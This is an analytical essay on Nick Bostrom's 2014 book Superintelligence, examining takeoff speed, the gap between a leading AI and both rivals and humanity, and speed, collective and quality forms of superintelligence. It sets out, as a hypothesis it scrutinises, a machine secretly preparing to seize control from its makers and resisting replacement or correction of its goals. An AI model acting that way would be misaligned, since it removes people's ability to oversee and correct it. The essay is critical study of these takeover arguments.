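# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence in the 2014 AI risk argument

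## The 2014 book and the shape of its argument

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, considered what might follow if people build superintelligent machines. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains of thought. He distinguished three forms, which outdo people by speed, by the number and organisation of the minds in them, or by the quality of their thinking. He also argued that the first superintelligent machine could gain enough power to take over the world, and that if it did so with the wrong goals, nobody would be able to correct them. Much of that argument depends on how far ahead the machine is and whom it is ahead of.

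Most parts of the argument are older than the book. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence dates from 1997. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific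 community. The book relaxes that exclusion by including a collective form of superintelligence. The political part of the argument goes back to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He thought one could form if a single agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, and that it might then last indefinitely. In a short 2009 essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, he still left open whether the transition to superintelligence would be abrupt and produce one dominant power or gradual and produce several. In the book he leans towards the abrupt version.

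### The levels on the takeoff diagram

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the rise of machine intelligence from the human level to far beyond humanity's combined ability. A diagram on page 63 of the first edition plots the capability of the most advanced machine system against time, as a single rising curve that passes several marked levels.

The lowest mark is the human baseline, which is what a representative adult can do intellectually with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. Takeoff begins when the curve reaches it. The civilization baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, is higher. Takeoff is complete when the system reaches strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the civilization baseline, though the system may go on improving. The remaining mark, the crossover, is the point beyond which the system itself, rather than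 engineers and the outside world, supplies most of the effort that improves it. Bostrom treats the height of the crossover as variable. In *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) placed it between the human and civilization baselines and thought the curve was probably an example, not a prediction.

The steepness of the curve determines the type of takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries.

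The first of these levels is far below the last. By the definition on page 52, a system that clearly beats the best individual people across many general fields is already a superintelligence. It may still be well below the civilization baseline, because billions of people with institutions and division of labour can do a great deal that no single genius can. Bostrom has a lower grade for such cases. He imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed, gets through the Library of Congress in a few weeks, and so becomes at least "weakly" superintelligent. In his story of a machine seizing power, by contrast, the system is strongly superintelligent before it starts its secret preparations. Evidence that an AI has overtaken the best human specialists, even in many fields at once, therefore does not show that it has reached that level.

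The diagram also leaves out future gains in human capability and rival machines, both of which the argument needs to consider. Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 values. This keeps the picture simple, but a system's height above the civilization baseline is then not its lead over the humanity it would actually meet, which would have later tools, quite possibly including weaker AI systems. The diagram also has only one curve, so it shows no rival machines. The caption mentions a further question that the drawing does not illustrate, which is how large a fraction of the world economy will take part in the takeoff.

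### The argument in six steps

The list below roughly reconstructs Bostrom's argument from the first eight chapters, because he never sets out the whole argument as a numbered list. A note in brackets marks each step that needs a large capability gap.

1. Machines can come to exceed human minds by a very wide margin.
2. Once a machine reaches the human baseline, its rise to strong superintelligence will probably be fast or moderate.
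3. One project is therefore likely to get far ahead of all the others and to hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. (Large gap between the leader and its rivals.)
4. The system which that project has built can take control of the world, from its makers as well as from everybody else. (Large gap between the AI and humanity, and between the AI and any rival AI.)
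5. Its goals will probably not be ours, unless its makers have taken special care and succeeded.
6. The first attempt to give such a system acceptable goals must therefore succeed, because there will be no second. (Large gap, carried over from steps 3 and 4.)

The opening claim is about the upper limit of what machines can become. Bostrom supports it by comparing the hardware and software of brains and computers. For instance, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and a microprocessor of the book's day ran about ten million times faster. These comparisons don't show when a machine will get far ahead of people, or whether several will do so together.

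The argument needs the claim about speed to get from a high ceiling to a particular moment of danger. Bostrom derives the claim from a simple equation that divides the effort spent on improving a system by the difficulty of improving it. If the rise takes days, a project that starts a month before its nearest competitor will finish before the competitor begins, but a month's lead hardly matters if the rise takes decades. Bostrom concedes that in a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, two projects might well be going through it at the same time. He therefore needs a separate argument, that leads widen as growth speeds up, to show that one project would stay far ahead. This makes the inference in step 3 much stronger for a fast takeoff than for a moderate one.

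Unlike the other steps, the step about goals requires no capability gap. It rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to want some of the same means, including their own survival and more resources. Bostrom's example is a machine that values only calculating the digits of pi. He thinks it would be technically much easier to build than one that values human welfare, and that it would have reason to gather matter and energy without limit and to remove anybody who might interfere. A weak machine could have the same goal, but Bostrom notes that weak agents are easy to control and can do little damage. The argument therefore needs the earlier steps about lead and control to get from a bad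 goal to a catastrophe.

The last step follows because a system that dominates the world and has its own goals would prevent people from replacing it or changing those goals. Bostrom calls a failure "malignant" only if it amounts to an existential catastrophe, and observes that such a failure can happen at most once. He also expects many ordinary engineering failures, in which a project runs out of money or its system never gets past a certain level, but these leave everyone free to try again.

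### Ahead of humanity, or ahead of other AIs

In this argument, "far ahead" can mean that the AI is far ahead of humanity, including the people who built it, or that the leading AI is far ahead of rival AIs.

Bostrom discusses the gap between rivals in his fifth chapter and the AI's power over people in his sixth, and he moves quickly from one to the other on page 95. He writes there that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. He then adds that the more immediate power lies in the system itself, which might assert itself against its own project as well as against the rest of the world. The fifth chapter treats the makers and their machine as one party competing with others of the same kind, but page 95 places the makers among the people the machine would have to overcome. A lead over other laboratories doesn't show that a system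 could assert itself against its makers, since a company might be two years ahead of every competitor with a system that its own engineers can still switch off.

Either gap can exist without the other. Suppose five laboratories complete their takeoffs within a few weeks of one another. Each system is then far above the civilization baseline, but no laboratory can dictate to the other four. Bostrom accepts that a slow takeoff could end with several such projects and no overwhelming leader. Or suppose one laboratory has a system at the human baseline and its rivals' systems are still far below it. Its lead is very large, but its system only has the general ability of one ordinary adult among billions.

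A single system would need both gaps to take control of the world. Bostrom comes close to saying this on page 99, where he notes that an agent's ability to shape the future depends not only on its absolute capabilities but also on its capabilities relative to those of other agents with conflicting goals. Those agents include any other AIs whose goals conflict with the leader's. If the other AIs also work reliably for people, the two gaps are no longer independent, because humanity is harder to overpower when it can call on AIs nearly as capable as the leader.

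Short statements of the argument tend to mention only one of two gaps, either between the AI and its rivals or between the AI and humanity, and leave the other implicit. Bostrom's own summary, on pages 115 and 116, has three points: first-mover advantage, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. First-mover advantage is an advantage over rivals who come later. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction from a university seminar, has a premise named "Superpower", on which an early superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. This premise compares the machine with people and doesn't mention other machines. Someone could accept either premise and reject the other without contradiction. A test in which an AI beats human experts is evidence about the gap with humanity, while a finding that one company's model is six months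 ahead of the next is evidence about the gap with rivals.

### How firmly Bostrom holds it

In the preface, Bostrom says he is not claiming that AI was on the threshold of a big breakthrough in 2014, or that anyone could date one precisely. He thought it somewhat likely that machines would surpass human general intelligence sometime in the 21st century. He had been careful about dates before. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, he promised "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the century, and in a 2008 postscript he explained that one could also make a case against, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than one half.

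Bostrom insists that the date of a takeoff and its steepness are separate questions. Some early critics overlooked this. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Miles Brundage (2015) complained of newspaper pieces that tried to debunk the worry by listing what current AI could not do. Such lists do not answer an argument about what happens after machines reach the human level, whenever that is. Rapid progress since 2014 makes the subject more pressing, but it does not by itself confirm that the later rise will be steep or that one project will pull far ahead of the others.

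"Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he writes on page viii, and he adds in an endnote that he does not know which ones. He thinks he has likely missed considerations important enough to invalidate some or all of his conclusions. He still thinks the alternatives in the literature are substantially worse, especially the view that people can reasonably ignore the prospect of superintelligence for now. He cannot exclude a slow takeoff. He also admits to "loose ends" in the three-point summary, since a project might keep its system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage or might succeed in giving it decent goals. He concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, a much weaker claim than a forecast that it will happen.

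Bostrom is not always so guarded. On page 65 he writes that a takeoff, if it comes, "will likely be explosive", a few lines after granting that nothing so fast and so large has ever happened outside myth and religion. A reader who remembers only the confident sentences will remember a stronger argument than the book makes. The conclusion is also less certain than any single step, because it depends on several claims all being true. To use invented numbers, if the claims about speed, lead, control and goals each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before, there would be about a 40% chance that all four were true. Bostrom would hardly be troubled by this, since he thinks an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even at a moderately small probability. But it matters to anyone who takes the conclusion as the expected course of events.

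Brundage admired the book but thought it hardly settled whether one system could rapidly outstrip everybody else. The doubts he collected from other researchers concern the early steps of the book's argument. The economist Robin Hanson could not see how one project would improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its rate of progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might keep machines from getting far above the human level.

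## Three forms of superintelligence and the claim that they are equivalent

Bostrom's third chapter divides superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms, though he grants that many other divisions are possible. At the start of the chapter, he claims that the three are equivalent in a sense that matters in practice, which would mean that it makes little difference which form arrives first. If the claim is wrong, a machine could have one form without the others, and its lead over humanity could be much smaller than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

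### Speed

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude (powers of ten) faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book that takes a person ten hours in 3.6 seconds. In a four-hour afternoon it could do 40,000 hours of thinking, or about four and a half years without a break, which is enough for a PhD thesis. At a million times human speed, it could do eight million hours of thinking in an eight-hour working day, or about 913 years without a break, which Bostrom rounds to a millennium. Somebody who works 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to work that many hours.

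To a fast mind, the outside world would seem slow. Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watching a friend drop a teacup, which seems to take several hours to reach the carpet. (A one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, so it would feel closer to an hour and a quarter.) Such a mind would prefer digital work, or would handle physical objects with tiny manipulators, because small limbs can move faster than large ones. Long-distance communication would also seem slow. Light takes about 0.13 seconds to go round the Earth, which would feel like 37 hours at a million times human speed, so fast minds that had to work together would want to be in the same building.

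Kevin Kelly, whose objection appears in *Superintelligence 6*, thinks slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking, so progress would speed up much less than thinking did. How much this matters depends on the work. A mathematician needs almost nothing from the physical world, but faster thinking wouldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Bostrom's endnotes also describe limits within the mind. An emulated person might go mad or fall into a rut over thousands of subjective years, and a mind with a fixed number of neurons would eventually have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned. He thinks engineers could design an artificial intelligence to suffer less from these problems.

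### Numbers and organisation

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system. Firms, universities and countries are examples of ordinary collective intelligence. By Bostrom's standard, neither a 50% larger world population nor a teaching method that fitted six hours of school into four would produce collective superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* accordingly treats corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence, but not of collective superintelligence.

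Bostrom's example of a loosely integrated collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication and coordination technologies but a million times our population, or seven quadrillion people instead of seven billion. He admits that a planet that size would implode, and asks us to set this aside. If one genius of the calibre of Newton or Einstein arises for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, while the real Earth has on average fewer than one. If MegaEarth's inhabitants found better and better ways to think together, they might eventually form a single large mind, which would be a quality superintelligence.

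By Bostrom's definition, a collective could be superintelligent without being wise. He imagines an organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet neglects precautions against existential risks and collapses after a short burst of growth.

The threshold for superintelligence oddly depends on its form. A speed superintelligence only has to outpace one human intellect, whereas a collective superintelligence has to far outperform every present cognitive system, including all seven billion people working together. A participant in *Superintelligence 5*, the session on this chapter in Katja Grace's 2014 reading group, doubted that a threshold that varies with the kind of entity could play an interesting part in the reasoning. It also complicates any talk of a gap. A mind running day and night at a thousand times human speed puts in as many hours as about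 4,400 full-time workers, roughly the staff of one large company. Hours are a crude measure, since a single mind needs no meetings and loses nothing in handovers, but the comparison shows that systems called superintelligent can differ greatly in how far they are above the civilization baseline, and that some may even be below it.

### Quality

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. No known mind is smarter than the smartest humans, so Bostrom explains the idea by comparing human minds with less capable ones.

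Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. Some large animals, such as elephants and whales, probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and humans have intensively trained some chimpanzees and dolphins. Yet all of these animals lack complex language, plan ahead very little and make at most rudimentary tools. Bostrom concludes that much of the human advantage comes from the particular structure of our brains and not from speed or numbers. A quality superintelligence would surpass our quality of thinking by at least as much as we surpass that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

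Bostrom then considers people who lack one specific ability. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune but do normally at most other things, and some autistic people have striking difficulty with social cognition but function well in other domains. He infers that ordinary human talents need specialised circuits as well as general intelligence, and that there may be valuable talents that no human has the circuits for. As an example, a participant in the reading group suggested the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", a mental module that would model how computer code behaves, much as our visual system models a room. A programmer who had one would simply notice bugs that people now spend hours hunting.

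The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence objects that individual and collective intelligence are hard to separate. In his view, people became intelligent as individuals because they needed to model one another to plan together, and human societies grew more complex as their members grew cleverer. He had the impression that Bostrom's book treats human intelligence as purely individual, which is unfair, since the book also discusses collectives. But his objection weakens the book's comparison between humans and animals. If people owe much of their success to language and tools they inherited from others, one human brain is less superior to one chimpanzee brain than that success suggests. Bostrom anticipates this point and replies that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers also have many distinctly human abilities, but he concedes in an endnote that such bands draw on everything their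 ancestors worked out. Trained chimpanzees are better evidence that the individual brain matters. They learn little of what their human teachers know, so something in the individual human brain must make it possible to use a culture.

Lawrence's point applies more strongly to machines. He notes that people can compute far more than they can communicate, while computers can share results about as fast as they produce them. Human minds are easy to count in large part because so little information passes between them. A billion programs that shared their memories every hour might reasonably count as a billion minds or as one.

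Quality is also hard to separate from speed. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. He observed that any person of normal intelligence, given enough scrap paper, could act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation with unlimited time and memory. In that formal sense, all minds are equal. An *FAQ* from August 1998 says that no amount of acceleration would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. The book argues in an endnote that practical differences depend on what a system can do with finite memory and in reasonable time. A person with an IQ of 85 could learn to work through a Turing machine's steps, but would presumably never discover general relativity.

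One member of the reading group proposed a test to distinguish speed from quality. Extra speed shortens every task in the same proportion, whereas better quality makes the time for certain tasks drop suddenly, as when a new algorithm comes within 15% of the best possible answer and the old one never could. Another member replied that the distinction is not so sharp. If a search that took n² steps now takes n log n, searching a million items takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, and a designer who searches 50,000 times faster may seem to have better judgement. Bostrom says in a later endnote that the distinction is blurred for AI that does not imitate the brain.

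### What each form does best

Bostrom uses "direct reach" for the problems a system can solve as it now is. He doubts that the three forms can be definitively ranked by direct reach, since much depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how clever the quality superintelligence is. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence does best at tasks with many steps that must be done in sequence. A collective superintelligence does best at tasks that its members can split into parts and then complete and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. It is also good at combining different skills and points of view.

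A quality superintelligence would have its greatest advantage on problems whose parts depend on one another so closely that nobody can solve or check them piece by piece. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hacks could match *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. He suspects that some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs involve such problems, and perhaps philosophy, at which he thinks our species may be barely competent. He wavers on whether speed could make up for quality. On page 58 he first puts such problems beyond the practical reach of both the other forms, but a paragraph later he allows that a speed superintelligence might solve some of them. His claim that quality has this advantage is plausible but hard to test, because he cannot say exactly which problems it applies to. He suggests in an endnote that nobody has tried very hard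 to list intellectual jobs that nobody can do, and that we may not be intelligent enough even to conceive of some of them.

Grace doubted that the collective form is equivalent to the other two. A baker can bake cakes faster, bake more of them or bake better ones, and in *Superintelligence 5* she wrote that collective intelligence seems to be a means of being faster or better, not a separate kind of intelligence. Compared with a single fast mind, a group has to divide the task, put more effort into communicating, and cannot act as one unit as quickly. A person thinking ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Organisations are also slow for their size. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee may step in at once, but the company's own intelligence went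 into procedures that it developed over months or years. Grace concluded that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can do, at least as well. She considered the diversity of a group as a counterexample, but answered that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

That conclusion goes slightly too far for human-like minds because of the memory limit in Bostrom's endnote. One expert running a thousand times faster will fill up a single memory, while a thousand experts have a thousand memories to use. Her main point still holds for work that is hard to divide.

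Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland attached rough numbers to the same comparison in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). They imagined one AI company with 4,000 researchers and one year to work, and another with 50 times as many researchers, each as good as the world's hundred best, and 50 years to work. Both have the same total computing power for the period. The second company stands for a laboratory whose automated researchers think 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess was that it would make progress about 20 times faster than the first. They assumed in effect that, at this scale, output grows as the 0.3 power of the number of researchers, so 50 times as many researchers produce only about three times as much. The exponent is a guess, but it shows how heavily the value of a collective depends on how hard it is for its members to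 work together.

### Whether more scientists yield more science

MegaEarth depends on the assumption that a vast number of geniuses would produce new ideas "at a furious pace". Phil Goetz, a member of the reading group, thought this plainly wrong. Ancient Athens produced Aristotle with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. Today there may be a thousand or ten thousand times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day, but nobody recognises a thousand Mozarts. Goetz had counted advances from four lists of important discoveries and inventions, and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, so the total had hardly changed. He blamed organisation, because a scientific community can pay attention to only so many papers and most of what it produces goes unread.

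Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One participant worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do, and earned a Nobel prize. A few years later, a publishable result required a stack of several perfect layers with wires in exact positions, and the participant found each new experiment much harder than the last. Goetz's view seems to imply that science would keep its present pace if we cut it back to its size in 1700, and this participant asked whether anybody seriously believed that. Another pointed out that each explanation fits the same counts, so we can't use them to choose between the explanations.

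Lists of great discoveries are weak evidence in any case, because people tend to pick out the most impressive work of each generation, however much other work it produced. But the worry persists. *How AI could slow scientific progress* summarises an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox", where the numbers of publications and researchers grow exponentially but breakthroughs fail to keep up.

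The two explanations have different consequences for a collective superintelligence. If attention is the bottleneck, most of MegaEarth's 700,000 geniuses are wasted until somebody reorganises its science. If the easy discoveries run out, MegaEarth will slow down too, but only after making in a few years the discoveries that would take us much longer, and it will still be far ahead of us on any given date. Running out of easy discoveries would also slow down a single mind, however fast or clever.

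### Why machines would outclass people

Bostrom argues that machines could go much further than biological brains in all of these directions. His main hardware comparisons, with figures from 2014, are these:

| | Human brain | Machine | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz | Processors run at about 2 GHz | A brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row each second. |
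| Speed of signals | At most 120 m/s along nerve fibres | Up to 300,000,000 m/s, the speed of light | For a signal to cross and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres. A machine could be as big as a dwarf planet. |
| Number of components | Just under 100 billion neurons | As many as people can build and power | Computers can fill warehouses. Brains have to fit inside skulls. |
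| Working memory | Four or five items at once | Much larger | A machine might grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work out step by step. |

Transistors are also more reliable than neurons, and processors do not tire after a few hours or decay over decades.

The advantages in software are less familiar and perhaps more important. Engineers can edit a program and observe the effect, which is very hard with a living brain. They can make as many copies as their hardware can run, and each copy starts with everything the original knew, whereas children inherit none of their parents' knowledge. A group of copies with one shared goal, which Bostrom calls a "copy clan", would avoid the conflicts of interest that waste so much effort in human organisations. Copies could also exchange memories, so a billion of them would all know what any one had learned in the past hour. Bostrom excludes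 early brain emulations from this because their memories would have no common format. Finally, designers could add special modules for programming, engineering or business strategy, which people have to tackle with slow, general-purpose thought.

Some items are less convincing than others. Large working memory puzzled some of the reading group, since anyone with a sheet of paper can already keep track of more than five things. If a mind has to compare everything in working memory in every possible order, five items allow 120 orders and nine allow 362,880, so nine would require about 3,000 times as many comparisons. That might be why human working memory is so small, and a machine would have the same problem. The comparison of neurons with processors is also less one-sided than it looks. In 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers, and the fastest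 supercomputer drew 17.6 megawatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts. Bostrom can accept all this because, he notes, his argument needs only one sufficiently large advantage, and copying alone would transform any economy that had it.

But a copy clan lacks some benefits of a human group. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that copies of one AI model share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Combining different perspectives is one of the two things Bostrom thinks collectives do best, and identical members have few to combine. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Doing so would mean giving up some of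 the uniformity that makes copies easy to coordinate.

### Equal reach, unequal time

Bostrom claims that the three forms are equivalent in their long-run "indirect reach", the problems a system could solve after first building better systems or tools. He argues that any of the three could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two, and could then solve any problem that those two can. A fast mind could spend subjective centuries designing a cleverer one, a clever mind could design faster hardware and copy itself, and MegaEarth's scientists could attempt both.

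Bostrom says on the same page that present humanity also has this indirect reach if people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. In this sense the humanity of 2014 and a quality superintelligence are equivalent, although most of the book is about how badly a contest between them could go for humanity. We therefore can't tell from equal indirect reach what a system can do now, or which of two systems would win if they competed.

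Bostrom acknowledges this, and adds that the three forms are much closer to one another than we are to any of them, because each could create the others faster than we could create our first. The practical importance of the equivalence claim depends on this addition, but he gives no figures for the times involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designing a quality superintelligence takes 1,000 years of consecutive thought, plus two years of experiments and chip-making that cannot be sped up. A mind at a million times human speed would finish the thinking in about nine hours and still need the two years. At a thousand times human speed, it would need three years in all. A rival that already had a quality superintelligence could act during those years. If a lead of months settles the outcome, as it might in Bostrom's fast takeoff, two systems with equal indirect reach could have very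 unequal chances of winning.

A collective could take even longer, because extra members do not shorten a series of steps that must be done in order. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they will not manage it in ten minutes, since they have to find improvements, install them, test them and begin again. He still thinks that automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, and that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. But he doubts that anyone can forecast when the explosion will happen without knowing how quickly the methods for dividing up research will improve.

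The equivalence also requires that each form be able to solve the problem of designing better minds. If that is one of the tightly entangled problems that defeat any number of ordinary minds, a large collective of such minds might never build a quality superintelligence, and even the indirect reaches of the three forms would differ. Bostrom states this condition explicitly for humanity but not for the three forms. He could reasonably answer that faster people or more people can manage whatever people can manage, but the equivalence would then rest on an assumption about what ordinary human intelligence can achieve.

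In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy argues that an artificial general intelligence could achieve all three forms, so there is no difference between such a system and a superintelligence. He concludes that this settles the debate about takeoff speed "from definitions", in favour of a "hard", or very fast, takeoff. But a definition cannot settle how long something takes, and a system that could become superintelligent might need an afternoon or thirty years to do so.

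The differences in direct reach also matter for limiting an AI's abilities. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes keeping an AI at or below the human level by restricting resources such as its memory, clock speed and electricity, but acknowledges that a system held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality. Extra hardware mostly lets a system run faster or in more copies, so limiting hardware would make it harder for such a system to gain speed or collective superintelligence, but would do much less to limit the quality of thinking it already had.

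## How a small lead is supposed to become a large gap

A project's lead over a rival can be measured as a lag, which is how much later the rival reaches the same capability, or as a capability gap, which is how far ahead the project is at a given moment. A six-month lag means a small gap if capability rises slowly, but if capability rises fast, it could separate a human-level system from one far beyond that level. Bostrom's case for a single leader therefore depends on how fast capability rises after machines reach the human baseline.

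### Effort divided by difficulty

The analysis starts from an equation on page 65:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. It can come from the project's engineers, the outside world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Doubling optimization power or halving recalcitrance would make intelligence rise twice as fast.

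Bostrom says the equation is only qualitative until somebody specifies how to quantify its terms. He adds that anyone who knew the effort and the resulting progress could calculate the recalcitrance. Since nobody has another way of measuring recalcitrance, the equation is closer to a definition than to a law that evidence could refute. Only the claims about how effort and recalcitrance will change near the human level could turn out false.

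Recalcitrance can rise and fall as work proceeds, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is mostly high for ways of raising intelligence without machines. Better diets do little for people who already eat well, and genetic enhancement takes effect only as children grow up. People already put vast effort into making organisations work better, but humanity's total capacity rises by perhaps a couple of percent a year. If human organisations ever grew into a collective superintelligence, he thinks the takeoff would almost certainly be slow.

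### Why improvement might get easier near the human level

Bostrom suspects that recalcitrance falls at about the point where machines match human intelligence. He gives three main reasons, two of which involve an "overhang", a stock of resources that nobody has yet put to use.

One such stock is hardware. When somebody first writes human-level software, the world may already have enough computers to run many copies of it at high speed. In the short run, doubling the spending buys about twice the computing power. A project whose system runs on a single PC could multiply its hardware by thousands for a million dollars, though scaling up a system that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more. Customised chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred.

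The gains a project could buy this way are mostly in speed and numbers. Bostrom thinks more computing power might also raise quality, but on page 72 he calls that case "less straightforward". Gains in quality would depend more on better algorithms, and he says it is hard to predict how difficult it will be to improve those of the first human-level AI.

The other stock is content, such as the text on the internet. Bostrom's machine becomes much more capable by reading the Library of Congress, without any change to its algorithms. Participants in *Superintelligence 6* wondered why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was learning to read. Developers later did roughly that, training language models on a large part of the public internet long before those models could match people at most work. The same objection applies to hardware, since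 a project that found extra computers cheap and useful would probably have bought them earlier.

One participant replied that a machine below some threshold might be unable to use these resources at all, but conceded that somebody would then have to explain the threshold. Another thought the timing made no difference, because a machine that already has the hardware and has done the reading will surpass people overall as soon as the quality of its thinking matches theirs. That seems right about the gap between the machine and humanity. It explains less about the gap between projects, because rivals would have been buying the same chips and reading the same internet all along.

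Bostrom's remaining reason is that a single insight might be missing. If everything else is in place when someone finds it, an AI could leap from below the human level to far above it. He adds that a leap could also occur if a system's general reasoning improved unnoticed while specialised tricks produced all its answers, and then overtook those tricks. He also draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks people exaggerate the distance in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein, so an AI that has slowly passed the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee might cross the whole human range in a month.

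A participant in the same session objected that both supporting cases describe how progress can go unnoticed rather than how hard progress is. The missing insight would make progress easy, but the participant thought such insights were rare on a large scale and no more likely in AI than in any other field. The insight's effect on the gap between projects depends on how long only its discoverer has it, because rivals who learn it within a week would benefit too.

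### Who supplies the effort

Effort should rise during the takeoff too. At first, most of it comes from people. A machine that shows spectacular promise will attract money and researchers, some of them for competing projects. Later, the system may supply most of the effort itself. Bostrom writes the total as O_system + O_project + O_world, the effort contributed by the system, the project building it and the rest of the world. The crossover comes when the system contributes more than the other two together. Beyond that point, any gain in the system's capability proportionally increases the effort that goes into the next one.

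Grace used Google to show how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. If Google makes web searches 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast as the last. If Google also drove its employees' cars and organised their thoughts, a 10% improvement in everything it did might make them nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would begin to matter.

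It is not certain that attention and money speed up research in the earlier phase. Grace looked at renewable energy, where public funding in rich countries jumped after the oil crisis of 1979, and found that several measures of progress hardly responded. Another participant in the session offered genome sequencing as a counterexample, since costs fell steeply after the Human Genome Project brought in money. The two examples suggest that the effect varies a good deal between technologies.

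Commenting on the next session in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Grace observed that if the rest of the world supplies most of the improvement before the crossover, it is presumably improving about as fast as the leading project. A project that relies on other people's research has little chance of pulling ahead of them. The case for a very large gap between projects therefore rests mainly on what happens after the crossover.

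### The two curves in Box 4

In Box 4 (pages 75 and 76), Bostrom applies the equation to two examples. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I. Then dI/dt = I/k, where k is a constant, so intelligence grows exponentially. It doubles at a fixed interval, which Bostrom thinks might be only seconds in some scenarios.

In the second example, a constant outside effort c improves the system before the crossover, and its capacity doubles every 18 months. Bostrom chose that figure to be roughly in line with Moore's law, the historical rise in computing power per dollar, combined with progress in software. Constant effort can only produce exponential growth if recalcitrance keeps falling as 1/I, so that each doubling of capacity makes the system twice as easy to improve. Growth before the crossover is then

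dI/dt = c / (1/I) = cI.

At the crossover I equals c, and the system adds its own effort to the outside effort. If recalcitrance goes on falling in the same way, growth becomes

dI/dt = (c + I) / (1/I) = I(c + I).

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and each later one is shorter. Capacity has grown a thousandfold after about 17.97 months (Bostrom gives 17.9), and the formula diverges to infinity at 18 months. He notes that physical limits would interrupt this growth by then, if nothing else already had.

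He also writes that the thousandfold gain amounts to speed superintelligence. This is one possible reading, but the symbol I stands for the system's capacity to improve itself, which could grow through faster thinking, more copies or better methods. Even if the whole gain came from speed, a human-like mind would only match the working hours of one large company, which is well short of strong superintelligence.

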